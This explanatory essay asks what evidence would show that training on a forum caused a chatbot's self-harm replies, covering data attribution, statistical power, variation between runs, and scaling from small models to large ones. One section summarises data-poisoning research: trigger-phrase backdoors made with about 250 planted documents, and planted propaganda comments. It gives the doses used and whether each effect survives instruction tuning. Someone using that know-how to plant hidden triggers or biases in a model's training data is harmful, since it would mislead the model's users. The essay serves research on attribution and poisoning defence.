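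They also traced an answer from dolly-v2-3b, an instruction-tuned model with about 3 billion parameters. Asked where fortune cookies originated, it answered China. The most influential Wikipedia article they found was about fortune cookies, but it said that they are not a Chinese tradition and that a similar biscuit existed in Japan in the 19th century. So a document can rank as most influential for a reply it contradicts. Similarly, the top-ranked page for a reply encouraging self-harm might be one that warns against self-harm.

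The search also narrowed the corpus to texts with a similar meaning before computing any scores. This saves a lot of computation but excludes text that influences a reply without resembling it. Bao and colleagues tested only facts, not harmful replies, and did not retrain a model without the highest-scoring documents.

Their formula also describes fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples, whereas in reinforcement learning the model trains on replies it wrote itself. If a forum changed what the base model tends to write, it would also change which replies received rewards, and the formula has no term for that. The omission could be serious, since Li and colleagues found that 4chan posts made a base model more toxic but left it less toxic after preference training. A method for tracing replies from a chatbot like the GPT-4o version that OpenAI withdrew would also have to account for how a document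 affects the model through the rewards.

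## What a causal claim about a forum would require

The question "Did the forum cause the chatbot's harmful replies?" might have more than one correct answer, even for a developer who could retrain the chatbot at will and count those replies perfectly. The answer can depend on what the model would have trained on instead of the forum, and on whether the question is about one particular chatbot or any model trained the same way.

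### Deleting, down-weighting and replacing the text

A developer can delete a forum's pages, give them less weight in training or replace them with other text. In an invented example, a chatbot encourages self-harm in 0.200% of its replies to a fixed set of messages. The developer changes only the forum's text and retrains the chatbot.

| Change to the forum's text | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| None | 0.200% |
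| 10% less weight | 0.199% |
| Deleted | 0.170% |
| Replaced with news articles | 0.180% |
| Replaced with posts from a peer-support forum | 0.150% |

Multiplying the effect of the 10% cut by ten gives an expected rate of 0.190% after deletion, which misses two thirds of the real effect. This could happen if a fraction of the forum's posts teaches the model most of what it learns from them. The drop of 0.05 percentage points in the last row includes any benefit from the supportive posts, so it overstates the harm done by the original forum.

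Influence functions estimate the effect of slightly changing the weight given to a training example. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared these estimates with the results of deleting an example and retraining. In tests on image, language and other tasks, the assumption of linear effects and the approximate inverse of the curvature matrix caused little of the mismatch. Most of it came from other differences between the two procedures. Retraining starts from random parameters, whereas the estimate starts from the finished model and stays close to it. Developers also usually stop training early, so a model that resumes training without the example changes partly because it trains for longer. Bae and colleagues regard these as differences in what is being measured rather than errors. Influence scores can therefore be accurate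 measures of one effect and still fail to predict what deleting a forum would do.

A user who received a harmful reply will want to know about the specific chatbot that wrote it. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that attribution methods normally predict how a newly trained model would behave on average. Their method fixes the starting parameters and the order of the training examples, so that only the data can change the result, and then calculates each example's effect through every step of training. When they fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B with various random 1% portions of the fine-tuning data removed, their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses. Applying this method to a chatbot's pretraining would require an exact record of a far longer run, as would other methods that follow training step by step.

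### Five kinds of claim

Matlin and colleagues separate five questions that people ask about training data. They wrote for developers who want to choose better data, but the same distinctions apply to a forum.

| Claim about the forum | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Its text contributed to the replies | An attribution estimate for a stated behaviour and a stated change to the data | Whether the estimate is a good guide to later training decisions |
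| Some property of the text explains the contribution | Inspection of the text and of competing explanations | Whether the model really depends on that property |
| The link predicts new cases | Predictions tested on evidence that played no part in forming them | Whether a correct forecast of attribution scores also predicts the effect of changing the data |
| Changing the text reduces the replies | A comparison that isolates the change and also covers side effects | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the change works elsewhere |
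| The text shaped a mechanism inside the model | A separately tested account linking text, internal activity and behaviour | Which data would be best for the next model |

The statement "the chatbot learned this from the forum" usually combines the first, second and fourth claims. Of these, only the fourth establishes dependence, and it requires at least one more trained model. The fourth claim does not require the fifth, because a developer can show that deletion works without knowing what happens inside the model.

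Even if removing the forum from the training data reduced the harmful replies, that would not show why the forum mattered. The model might have learned from its posts to encourage self-harm, or might only have learned slang it needs to follow some conversations. To separate these explanations, researchers could train one model without the posts that endorse self-harm and another without an equal number of the forum's other posts.

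The comparison also has to cover side effects, because a chatbot that simply refused to discuss self-harm would give fewer harmful replies too.

### How many replies a test needs

Suppose that deletion lowers the rate of harmful replies from 0.20% to 0.17%, as in the invented example. The standard formula for the number of replies needed from each model is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

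where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference where none exists to 5%. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. Then

n = 2.80² × (0.001996 + 0.001697) ÷ 0.0003² ≈ 322,000

With 320,000 replies each, one model would produce about 640 harmful replies and the other about 544. Chance alone typically moves the difference between two such counts by about 34, so a gap of 96 would usually be detectable.

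The number of replies needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. If deleting the forum halved the rate from 0.20% to 0.10%, about 23,500 replies per model would be enough. If it lowered the rate only to 0.19%, the test would need about 3 million per model.

Nobody could read that many replies, so researchers would need a classifier to count the harmful ones. If it wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 harmless replies, the measured rates would be about 0.30% and 0.27%, and the test would need about 500,000 replies per model even if the classifier caught every harmful reply. The messages sent to the models would also have to vary, because thousands of replies to the same ten messages would show little about how the models respond to others.

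### Variation between training runs

A large enough sample can show that two models differ, but not that the forum caused the difference. Each training run begins with random parameters and processes the documents in a random order, so two models trained on identical data also differ.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was mostly stable, although two of the largest models were outliers. Models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers, and their scores for gender bias varied widely. The researchers suspect that unreliable bias tests caused much of that last variation, which would be a problem for tests of self-harm encouragement too.

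Safety can also vary after fine-tuning on the same data with the same settings. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the random seed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) studied 150 one-billion-parameter models and attributed 49% of the variation in the rate of unsafe replies to the pretraining data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed.

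Suppose that the rate of harmful replies varies between runs on the same data with a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of

0.02 × √2 ≈ 0.028 points

which is almost as large as the forum's effect of 0.03 points. Collecting more replies from the same two models does not reduce it. With R runs per condition, it falls to 0.028 ÷ √R. For 80% power, it must be no more than 0.03 ÷ 2.80 ≈ 0.011, so R must be at least 7, even with unlimited replies. With ten runs per condition, each model would still have to give about 110,000 replies.

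Fourteen runs would take a lot of compute, about 280,000 processor-hours if each used as much as a run in *Alignment Pretraining*. Matlin and colleagues give an example protocol with at least three runs per condition. Under the same assumptions, a study with three could reliably detect only differences of about 0.046 points or more.

Researchers can reduce the noise by pairing runs, with both models starting from the same parameters and training on the remaining documents in the same order. Li and colleagues did this when they tested LoRIF on single deleted examples. To measure 50 deletions with 50 seeds, they trained GPT-2 small 2,550 times on a tiny dataset. Pairing helps less as the two runs diverge, and small differences have far longer to grow in pretraining than in those runs.

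Vary and colleagues compared the variance between runs on the same data with the variance between runs on different random subsets of the data. The same-data variance was 0.39 times the subset variance for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, but 3.43 times for an image classifier. Deleting one forum changes very few documents compared with drawing a different random subset, so the noise between runs would probably be much larger relative to the effect of the deletion.

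Influence scores have this problem too. *f-INE* (2025) gives a case in which the same training example scored high when it appeared early in training and much lower when it appeared later.

An average can also hide part of a forum's effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) shows that some training examples greatly change the spread of results between runs without necessarily changing the mean. Suppose nine of ten models trained with a forum never encourage self-harm, while the tenth does so in 2% of replies. If all ten models trained without the forum did so in 0.2% of replies, the averages would be equal. But the difference would matter a great deal to a company that trains and releases one model, so researchers should report the results of every run.

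### Why a small share can matter

The 10,000-page forum in the earlier example would make up about 0.0005% of the pages in a Common Crawl archive. Experiments with planted text show that a share that small could still matter.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Planting 100 documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, which is smaller than the forum's share of pages.

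This result refutes the argument that a forum is too small to have any effect, but it doesn't show that ordinary forum posts work the same way. Only the planted documents showed the models what should follow the trigger, so no other text in the corpus counteracted them. A message from a distressed user resembles text on many other pages, including news reports, medical advice and support-group posts, most of which suggest a different reply. The planted documents also all taught the same simple behaviour, while a forum's members disagree with one another. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour survives post-training, or whether more complex behaviours need more documents.

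Even the effect of planted examples can depend on the rest of the training data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments in which planted examples led models to answer someone called Michael in German. Training on planted examples alone produced almost none of this behaviour. When mixed with 100,000 clean examples, 500 planted ones produced it in Qwen3-8B, but 400 did not. In training sets of a fixed size, the behaviour became more common and then less common as the planted share grew. A count of harmful posts is therefore not enough to predict their effect, at least in fine-tuning.

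Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested more forum-like text in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They added short comments favouring one company over a rival to the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They measured how often each model gave the favoured company's name the higher probability in new statements. The table shows the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

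| Model size | Comments' share of tokens | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

In the larger base model, a hundredth as much planted text produced more than half the effect. The planted comments were formatted as exchanges between a user and an assistant. Most of their effect disappeared after the researchers instruction-tuned the models on example chat and safety answers, which included none of the planted comments. Comments without user and assistant labels, making up 0.1% of the tokens, shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter base model by 18.2 points but had no measurable effect after instruction tuning.

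This is closer to a forum's influence than gibberish is, but the comments were still unusually uniform. Each experiment used only 40 short texts, so even at the lowest share, the largest model must have been trained on each one a couple of hundred times. Members of a real forum write different posts, and a preference between two companies is much simpler than an attitude to self-harm.

Not every effect of bad text is so insensitive to its share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. If ε is the corrupted share, the damage approximately followed

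damage = C × εᵃ

where C and a changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Such a law makes it risky to infer the effect of a small dose from that of a large one. The forum's share is about a 20,000th of the 10% that 4chan posts made up in one of the experiments described earlier. If a were 1, its effect would be 20,000 times smaller. If a were 0.5, it would be only about 140 times smaller, and if a were 2, 400 million times smaller. Nobody has measured which curve, if any, self-harm encouragement follows.

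### From small models to large ones

Researchers would probably test a forum's effect on small models first, because repeated pretraining is expensive. Their results might or might not hold for a commercial chatbot, depending partly on what they measure.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of different sizes on ten training sets and compared their losses on six collections of test text. Ranking the training sets by loss generally gave much the same order for models with 57 million parameters as for models with 760 million, even though the smaller models used 175 times less computation. The agreement was weaker on two collections, both made up of factual questions, where the results of the smallest models, with 40 million parameters, predicted those of the large models poorly.

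*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, with three random seeds each. The results of models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two corpora would produce the more accurate billion-parameter model about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions were better on tests where scores varied widely between corpora but little between repeated runs. A corpus with one forum deleted is almost identical to the original, so this comparison would be among the hardest to predict.

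Training settings can also reverse a result. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a web corpus with a more heavily deduplicated version. A small GPT-2 model did better with the first corpus at one learning rate and better with the second at a slightly higher one. Across 23 datasets, training the small models at a learning rate about 30 times lower than usual largely fixed this problem. The rank correlation between their results and those of well-tuned billion-parameter models then exceeded 0.95.

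That remedy may not suit a study of harmful replies. Wang and colleagues ranked datasets mainly by how well the models predicted text, and a model trained at such a low rate would probably write too poorly to hold a conversation. Researchers could instead compare the probability each model assigns to a fixed set of harmful replies. Magnusson and colleagues found that small experiments were often more informative when scored by the probability of answers rather than the number of correct answers. But a change in the probability of harmful replies might not carry over to what a chatbot writes after post-training.

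In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, when the share of planted comments was highest, the smallest model kept about 40% of their effect after instruction tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Testing only the smallest would have overestimated how much survives in larger models. For self-harm, an estimate from a small model could be too high or too low, since a larger model might also learn a community's attitudes from fewer posts. None of these studies included a model close to the size of a leading commercial chatbot. A more convincing study would measure the forum's effect at several model sizes, with the same kind of post-training each time, and check whether it changes steadily with size.

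### What outsiders cannot test

When a developer keeps its corpus secret, outsiders cannot confirm that the corpus contains a forum's pages, compute influence scores for the actual training documents, or train a matching model without the forum. Public archives are not a reliable substitute. Graf and colleagues warn that the crawlers of major AI companies may differ from Common Crawl's in scope, frequency and filtering.

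Outsiders can measure how often a chatbot encourages self-harm and compare one release with the next. But releases usually differ in many ways, including their post-training, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of training on a particular forum.

Open models allow better tests. Magnusson and colleagues released models trained on the Dolma corpus with and without its Reddit subset, including three one-billion-parameter runs of each version. Researchers could give these six models the same post-training and compare their replies to people who disclose thoughts of self-harm. No one appears to have published such a comparison. It would measure the combined effect of Reddit's supportive, harmful and unrelated communities. With only three runs per version, it could detect only a large effect, and the result would apply to those models, not to a commercial chatbot.

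A search tool that returned page counts by web address, along with matching passages, would show whether the forum was in a commercial chatbot's pretraining data without releasing the whole corpus. Access to the base model would let researchers check whether the behaviour was already there before post-training, which could also have produced it. Several models trained on the same data would show how much the rate of harmful replies varies by chance. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten 7-billion-parameter models that would suit this purpose, but its creators have not released it.

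To test whether the replies depend on the forum, the developer would have to retrain the chatbot without it, or let outsiders do so on the developer's computers. Outsiders would not need to see the rest of the corpus. They could choose the forum, the replacement text, the test messages and the number of runs in advance, and the developer could agree to publish the result whatever it was. The developer could start with smaller models from the same family, trained on the same corpus. If deleting one forum made no difference, the next test should delete similar forums together, because the model may learn the same things from each of them.
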